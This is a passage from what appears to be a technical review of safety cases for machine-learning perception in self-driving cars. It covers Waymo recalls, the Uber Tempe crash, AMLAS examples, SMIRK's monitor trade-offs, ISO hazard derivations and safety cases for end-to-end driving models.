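The comparison also leaves out the situations in the recalls. The human rates in Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and so does the IIHS study, as Collision Repair Mag notes, so the comparison does not cover closed freeway lanes. Passing a school bus is not a crash, so the violations in Austin do not affect the rates. A system with a low crash rate can still have a serious weakness in a rare situation, much as a detector with high overall recall can still miss certain people every time.

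When broken down by place or condition, the data soon become too sparse to support firm conclusions. The IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% above that of human drivers, but over only 555,000 miles. At their average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by almost half. Jang also cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared crashes under matched conditions. It found that crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance were less likely in most situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. The study combined quite different systems, so it does not show that Waymo's cars have this weakness, but it gives a reason to look at dusk separately.

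The mileage also spans many software versions. Waymo's 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) exceed the 300 million km that the earlier calculation required for a claim about fatal accidents, but that calculation assumed an unchanging system. The August 2025 release introduced a new failure within weeks.

### What the records leave out

Field records are useful for finding triggering conditions that nobody planned for. Few analysts would predict, for example, that a car would pass a school bus to make way for it. The records also expose failed assumptions, such as Uber's belief that an operator would watch the road, and show whether a remedy worked outside the test track.

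Crash reports, recalls and field data seldom trace a failure back to training. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field of NHTSA's recall form blank in its filings on school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Elsewhere in the school-bus filing, Waymo explains which functions interacted, but not what in the data or training made the new predictions wrong when a bus was standing still.

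The construction-zone filing is vaguer. Waymo states that the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first explanation suggests a problem in how the car chooses between risks and the second a problem in perception, and the two need different tests. Readers cannot tell which applied to any of the seven cars in May. Similarly, the NTSB's timeline for Tempe records each class the system assigned but not why the classifier kept changing its output.

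Companies may know more than they publish, because they have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little. They may also not know the cause themselves, because tracing it to the training requires the kind of controlled retraining described earlier, and a company can often stop the behaviour sooner by adding a rule or closing a road to its vehicles.

Crash reports have gaps too. Operators must report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA on a form that includes a written narrative. Jang used a language model to classify the narratives and checked the results against the form's other fields. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the narrative did not mention it. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the robotaxi struck the other party, but the language model, working from the operator's description, classified only seven that way. Causes inferred from such narratives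 therefore partly reflect the operator's view of events.

The researchers in the sepsis case could go further because they had the model's scores and the patients' outcomes for every hospital stay, including those in which nothing went wrong. Robotaxi companies have equivalent data, but outside researchers mostly see the crashes.

### Reopening a claim in the safety case

A field failure is a defeater for some claim in the safety case. The developers have to find out which claim, because a fix for the visible behaviour may leave the faulty claim in place. The table sorts the cases by Burton and Herd's five claims. These assignments are judgements based on the public record, and the companies' internal evidence might change them.

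| Field finding | Claim to reopen | Evidence that could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's system predicted no crossing path for a person away from a crosswalk | G2, specification | A requirement for such crossings, and tests in which the class changes while the person walks |
| A Waymo car detected deep water but drove on | G2, specification | A rule for when to stop, with tests at different depths and speeds |
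| The sepsis model relied on doctors' own suspicions | G3, data | Results that use only information from before doctors suspected sepsis |
| A remote assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus | G4, design, which includes operation-time checks | The measured error rate of assistants on this question |
| Waymo's new predictions made cars pass school buses | G6, operation, which includes safe updates | Tests of old functions with every new release |
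| Cars entered closed lanes again after a fix | G5, evaluation | Trials at closures that played no part in developing the fix |

The school-bus recall shows how one event can reopen more than one claim. Suppose the safety case stated that a car stays stopped until a school bus withdraws its stop arm, and cited tests of an earlier release. The event of 22 September would rebut that claim for the new release. It would also undercut the broader claim that Waymo's release tests detect when a change in one function disturbs another. The November update would restore the first claim if it works, but the second would have to be addressed separately, because the same tests support the safety of every other behaviour the release might have altered.

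The January event is a reason to re-examine the claim about remote assistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars ask about 1,000 school buses a month and that assistants wrongly answer "No" in one case out of 200. Five cars a month would pass a loading bus, however good the driving software was. Waymo could train the assistants better or require a second answer. It could also change the safety contract so that the car remains stopped while its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says. This would remove most of the reliance on the assistant, but the car may wait a long time behind something that only looks like a stop arm.

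After the fix, the developers need to decide how much trouble-free operation is enough to show that it worked. The closest thing to an independent trial is a lane closure, counted once however many cars pass it. Miles are the wrong unit because a car can drive thousands of them without meeting a closed lane. Counting cars is also misleading because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, which is why the 13 events in the first construction-zone recall fell on only three dates, with seven on a single day. To claim with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than one closure in 500, Waymo would need about 1,500 different closures without an entry.

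Before lifting the restriction, the team should set that number and the number of new events that would bring the restriction back. Otherwise it will be tempted to treat a summer without new events as evidence, even if the cars met few closures. Staged trials can supply closures faster than ordinary traffic, provided they include layouts other than those in Phoenix and the Bay Area that prompted the fix. Until the count is complete, the safety case can still support driving on city streets, where its evidence does not depend on how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

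## Complete safety arguments for single components

A company can reopen a claim in its safety case only if someone recorded the claim with its evidence. Engineers have published a few safety arguments for single learned components in enough detail for outsiders to check the steps. The two most detailed follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York.

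### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with a set of argument patterns. Each pattern is a diagram of claims with blanks that developers fill in with the details of their component. Each stage of the process produces one completed pattern, and together these patterns form the component's safety case.

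1. Scoping: developers work out which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component has to meet, whatever technology it uses. For example, it must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.
2. Requirements: they translate this into something testers can measure on a model. One such requirement is that a box may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian.
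3. Data: they specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: they train candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. Verification: people who took no part in the development test the model on new data.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the larger system and test it there.

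The team may have to return to an earlier stage after a poor result at any point. If the model fails in fog, for instance, the team may need more images of fog or a different requirement.

An AMLAS safety argument explicitly assumes that the vehicle's engineers identified the right safety requirements. An AMLAS case for Uber's detector could have been complete and still left out people who cross away from a crosswalk. Developers therefore need a separate safety case for the whole vehicle to support that assumption.

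*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised AMLAS, mainly at the deployment stage. Developers now log their assumptions about the hardware, the software libraries and the inputs the model will receive. Researchers have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis. In a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the case would still count as a success when calculating recall.

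### From missed stop signs to a score of 0.90

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a camera that has to recognise stop signs. Hawkins used the same example in a January 2025 guide to ISO/PAS 8800 for the British Standards Institution. The vehicle's safety analysis first limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers then consider the frame rate, the braking distance and how the decision software combines frames, and derive three requirements:

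- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Converting a limit on missed signs into a limit on missed frames depends on how the misses cluster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car passes 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss only one. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes 30 images per second records about 170 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. If misses were independent, a detector with 95% recall would detect every sign in many of those frames. A detector that finds 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames and the twentieth in none also meets the 95% requirement, but it misses 25 of the 500 signs.

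False detections raise the same problem. If they occur in 1% of frames, the detector could report up to 18 nonexistent signs a minute. The decision software can filter out scattered errors by requiring several detections in a row, but this does not work for an advertising board that resembles a stop sign in every frame.

The engineers then replace the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall. Average precision is the area under this curve. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. Testers measure the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

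A detector can reach an average precision of 0.90 and still break the original requirements. If it finds 92% of the signs without false detections and never finds the rest, its average precision is 0.92, but it misses 8% of the signs instead of the permitted 5%. It can also locate signs too inaccurately. A box with 80% of the sign's true width and height, centred on the sign, has an overlap of 0.64, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. A vehicle that judged distance by the size of this box would place a sign 80 metres away at 100 metres, an error of 20 metres instead of 1.2.

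Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the 0.90, and proposes calculating distances from the images to show that an overlap too poor for the score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But safety requires the converse, that every box good enough for the score also satisfies the limit. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping three separate measurements.

Borg and colleagues set separate requirements for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images. It may make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. To limit clustered misses, they also require that in 99% of five-image sequences, each lasting half a second, the detector miss a pedestrian at most once. This is better than a plain average, although the remaining 1% of sequences could all involve the same person.

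### Data that stand in for the road

The traffic-sign images came from Germany, but the car is meant for British roads. The developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain. They also argued that the car's camera, though a different model from the one that took the images, performs comparably and has the same resolution. But removing signs does not add the British signs missing from the data or change the surroundings, such as the side of the road on which most signs stand. The gap may matter little for stop signs, which look very similar in the two countries, but the data requirements call for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations.

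The requirement for completeness is even harder to meet. The example lists six features of the environment. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes of sign in every combination would take 74,304 images, and the collection has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible, so fewer images are needed, but most of the possible combinations would still have very few. The developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

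SMIRK's developers generated all their data in a simulator, so the labels were exact. They chose a very small operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Of the simulator's eight human figures, three appeared in the development data, two in the internal test data and three in the verification data, so the detector could not score well merely by recognising a figure from training.

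The verification set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they show only three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The set therefore provides only three trials of whether the detector copes with new clothing or body shapes, however many images the simulator produces.

The non-pedestrian examples were even less varied. A real recording contains thousands of background objects that a detector can learn to ignore, but the simulator contained only what the developers added, and hardly anything varied except the moving clouds. Borg and colleagues found that the detector needed images of cylinders in training to learn the difference between pedestrians and simple shapes. They then tested it with spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids, which reveal little about how it would respond to a dog or a traffic cone on a real road.

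### What the tests support

Fog was the main concern for the traffic-sign detector. The testers used DeepCert, a tool that combines testing with formal verification, to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images. For a given image, formal verification can prove that no haze below a certain level changes the model's answer. The chosen model's average precision stayed at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

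The haze level of 0.5 supports a claim about driving only if we know how much fog on a real road it corresponds to. The requirement covers fog from "none" to "high", but Hawkins does not convert these words into haze levels. If "high" means more than 0.5, the model fails the requirement. The stated aim is to recognise signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and testing this would require measuring how well human drivers recognise signs in the same fog.

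The training images may add to the problem, because the developers also used simple mathematical models to create the fog in them. A detector trained on artificial haze may perform worse in real fog. Paterson and colleagues describe their haze curve as illustrative and note that the accuracy of the boxes needs another verification method. The example is best read as a demonstration of how to connect evidence to claims, rather than as proof that a particular detector is safe.

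Hawkins ends the example before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues continue it from there. The vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights with less precision. This can lower performance, so the developers have to repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware.

SMIRK's tests went further, since they included braking. Borg and colleagues selected 25 of the 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, which together covered every pair of conditions, and repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK started to brake in all 50 runs. Even if these runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

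Two of the original 25 scenarios ended in a collision but still counted as passed, because the criterion was that SMIRK should brake. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit them at 15.99 metres per second. The collision came after about a second, and even moderate braking at 4 m/s² would have reduced the speed by about 4 metres per second by then. Detection was immediate, so the reason the car barely slowed probably lies elsewhere in the braking chain or in the simulation, and a safety case for the detector alone would not have revealed it.

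### What SMIRK's monitor cost

SMIRK brakes only if an object passes several checks. The radar first reports an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. The detector then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image, and a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar objects well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. In that case, SMIRK rejects the detection.

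The developers added the monitor to prevent braking for objects that are not pedestrians. Without it, the detector made too many false detections to meet its requirement. The table gives the results within 80 metres.

| | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with monitor | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
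| Images with a missed pedestrian | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

In the internal test, the monitor removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these misses, 2,546 were in images of the road worker, whom the detector had found almost every time without the monitor.

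The road worker is the only man in the verification set, so the results for "males" describe only him. The monitor's poor performance on him is more likely due to his appearance than to his sex. It was trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the internal test used two more people dressed in similar styles. Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor that rejects unusual inputs also rejects correct answers.

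SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it. If the monitor rejected the road worker before the brakes came on, the car would not brake for him later. This did not happen in the four original braking scenarios with the road worker.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but whether it meets the one on sequences depends on which limit applies. The requirement as written allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%. Under the written limit, the detector meets the requirement on its own but not with its monitor.

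The trade might still be reasonable for SMIRK. Its hazard analysis assumes that a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about sudden braking for no reason. In a driverless car, nobody could make up for the added misses.

### Tracing a hazard down to its causes

AMLAS starts after someone has decided that a component matters for safety. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) show how that decision can go wrong. They consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and uses a perception component to determine whether the car is on a suitable road.

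ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. For unintended activation of this feature, the rating is low enough that ordinary quality management suffices. ISO 21448 still requires further assessment of the same hazard, because it can cause severe injuries and the driver cannot always control it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a car on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The component wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the driver accepts the offer to let go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane.

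They trace this hazard through a cause tree to a possible learning problem in the component, then derive nine requirements using ISO/PAS 8800. Among them are these:

- The component classifies the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres.
- Every ten minutes it checks its sensors, and it recalibrates or switches to another sensing mode if the satellite position has drifted by more than 10 metres.
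- If its confidence falls below 0.80, the system alerts the driver and slows down.

The derivation makes each number traceable, which also makes gaps easy to find. For example, a constant position error of 7 metres is larger than the model has to tolerate but too small to trigger recalibration, and it could be enough to confuse two neighbouring roads. The confidence limit does not help if the component assigns high confidence to the wrong road.

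The two halves of the first requirement set very different standards. At five classifications per second, a component makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 errors, while the second half permits one. Even one error in ten hours may be too many. At 100 km/h, that is one error per 1,000 km, while the paper's example of an acceptable risk is one undesired event per million kilometres. The argument therefore needs evidence that no more than one in 1,000 false classifications leads to such an event. Abbaspour and colleagues present the derivation as a proof of concept and did not train or test a model.

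In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller traced causes through a whole machine, a small Siemens rover that detects pedestrians with a camera and measures distances with ultrasound. Safety engineers traditionally use fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of broken parts lead to a hazard. Zeller added "deficiencies" to these trees, each consisting of an insufficiency and the condition that triggers it. An analyst can then find combinations such as a failed ultrasonic sensor and a pedestrian the camera misses in low light, which separate analyses for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 might overlook. The tree shows where a protective measure is missing, but Zeller did not yet have a way to assign probabilities to deficiencies.

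### How the cases compare

| | Traffic signs | SMIRK | Hands-off driving | Siemens rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root causes identified | Too little heavy rain, uneven numbers of signs, foreign signs | Few objects other than pedestrians, few close-up images | A possible learning problem | Insufficiencies with their triggering conditions |
| Measures | Synthetic images, merged and thinned classes | Cylinders in training, a monitor that is off within 10 metres | Three kinds of sensor, confidence limit, recalibration | Combining camera and ultrasound |
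| Evidence | An illustrative curve for haze | Independent image tests and simulated braking | Traceable requirements | A fault tree without probabilities |
| Left open | Whether haze matches real fog and 0.90 matches the three requirements | Whether anything carries over to real streets and people | Whether any model can meet the requirements | How likely each combination is |

SMIRK has the strongest evidence, partly because its developers published results that count against their own design. The cylinders are also the table's clearest example of a design-time measure that developers linked to its root cause by experiment. None of the four cases ends with a failure rate for real driving. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles but does not return to it. Verification data in AMLAS deliberately contain many difficult cases, so developers would have to weight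 the results by how often each condition occurs on the road to get such a rate.

These gaps are easier to close when the function is simpler, as in the chassis-control case described earlier. That case comes from *Safety assurance of machine learning for chassis control functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021), which Burton cites in the causal model.

For example, suppose a function has four measured inputs and engineers divide each into 20 steps, giving 160,000 combinations. At 100 tests per second, they can try them all in under half an hour. If the model is also interpretable, they can check that it does nothing unexpected between the steps. SMIRK's camera delivers 360,960 pixels per image, so its testers can only try a sample of the possible images.

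### Judging the case for a whole vehicle

The safety case for a driverless car must combine many component arguments with evidence about hardware, remote assistance and daily operation. Reviewers need a way to judge whether the whole case is believable. The 2025 paper *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* outlines Waymo's method, which the company describes as layered, credible and dynamic.

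The layers divide the system's hazards into groups, and Waymo sets acceptance criteria within each. The company establishes credibility through a Case Credibility Assessment, in which it judges whether the claims are reasonable and whether the arguments and evidence deserve trust. This resembles the separate confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011. The dynamic part treats safety first as a property that emerges during development, then as a prediction that the company finds acceptable before release, and finally as confidence that grows with experience.

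Waymo (2020) had already described the link between approval and operation in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Monitoring after release shows whether the vehicles meet the metrics used to approve them. The school-bus violations did not affect crash rates, so monitoring would detect them only if one of the metrics counted such violations.

The assessment is useful because it examines the quality of the argument itself. But the company that makes the safety case also assesses it, and outsiders cannot tell from a published method how well a particular release did. They would need the evidence behind individual claims, which Borg and colleagues provided for SMIRK.

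### When there is no separate component

For all these methods, engineers must be able to identify a component and specify its output. This is difficult with end-to-end driving models, which developers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands. Such a model may produce no list of pedestrians from which testers could measure recall. Even if it does, the path may depend on other information inside the network. In the experiment with SparseDrive, the collision rate nearly halved after retraining, and the researchers concluded that better detection could not explain the drop.

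Developers can move the safety contract to the path and require, for example, a minimum distance from every pedestrian. This requirement relates more directly to harm than a detection score does. But a violation no longer shows whether the model overlooked the pedestrian, misjudged her movement or gave too much weight to maintaining speed, and each of these errors calls for different training data. If the camera and lidar feed the same network, engineers also cannot easily calculate how often one compensates for the other.

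*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, finds that the public evidence for such systems still consists mainly of benchmark results. Developers have added many protective features, including emergency braking and training penalties for collisions, but formal verification of these large models is much less developed.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, March 2026) presents a safety case for one such model, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. VLA stands for vision, language and action. The model also accepts instructions in everyday language and can comment on what it is doing. This adds a hazard that a pedestrian detector does not have, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

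Yu and colleagues divide much of the argument by driving situation. They list nine, such as overtaking, turning round and reversing, and analyse what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They use one pattern to argue that the model rejects dangerous instructions and another to argue that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a model that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first.

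This is a sensible way to organise a safety case for a system without separate components, but the case still depends on perception. The model can recognise an instruction to reverse as dangerous only if it detects the person behind the car. The analysis includes proper processing of the camera's information among SimLingo's functions, so developers must still show that perception works, now without a separate detector to test. The procedure also has developers search the system's documents for evidence that supports each of the lowest-level claims. They should search equally hard for evidence against those claims, or the case will suffer from the confirmation bias that Hawkins warns about.

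*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) instead divides the argument by type of cause. It adapts a factory quality-control scheme that sorts causes into people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment, and applies it to the development of an end-to-end system. Training data could count as a material, for instance. Developers can then argue about root causes even when the model has no visible parts. The framework also follows Assurance 2.0 in recording possible defeaters alongside the claims. Developers still need to test the finished vehicle, because good materials and methods do not guarantee a safe path.

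Developers can also add a separate component that monitors the model. *Argus* (2025) presents a monitor that takes over when it recognises a hazard and later returns control. Its developers tested it with three end-to-end systems, including UniAD, and report that it prevented 64.38% of safety violations. More than a third remained, and a manufacturer would have to measure the share again after each retraining. A monitor has a defined task and an output that testers can check, so developers can build a component argument for it, though that argument will again have to show that the monitor locates pedestrians correctly.
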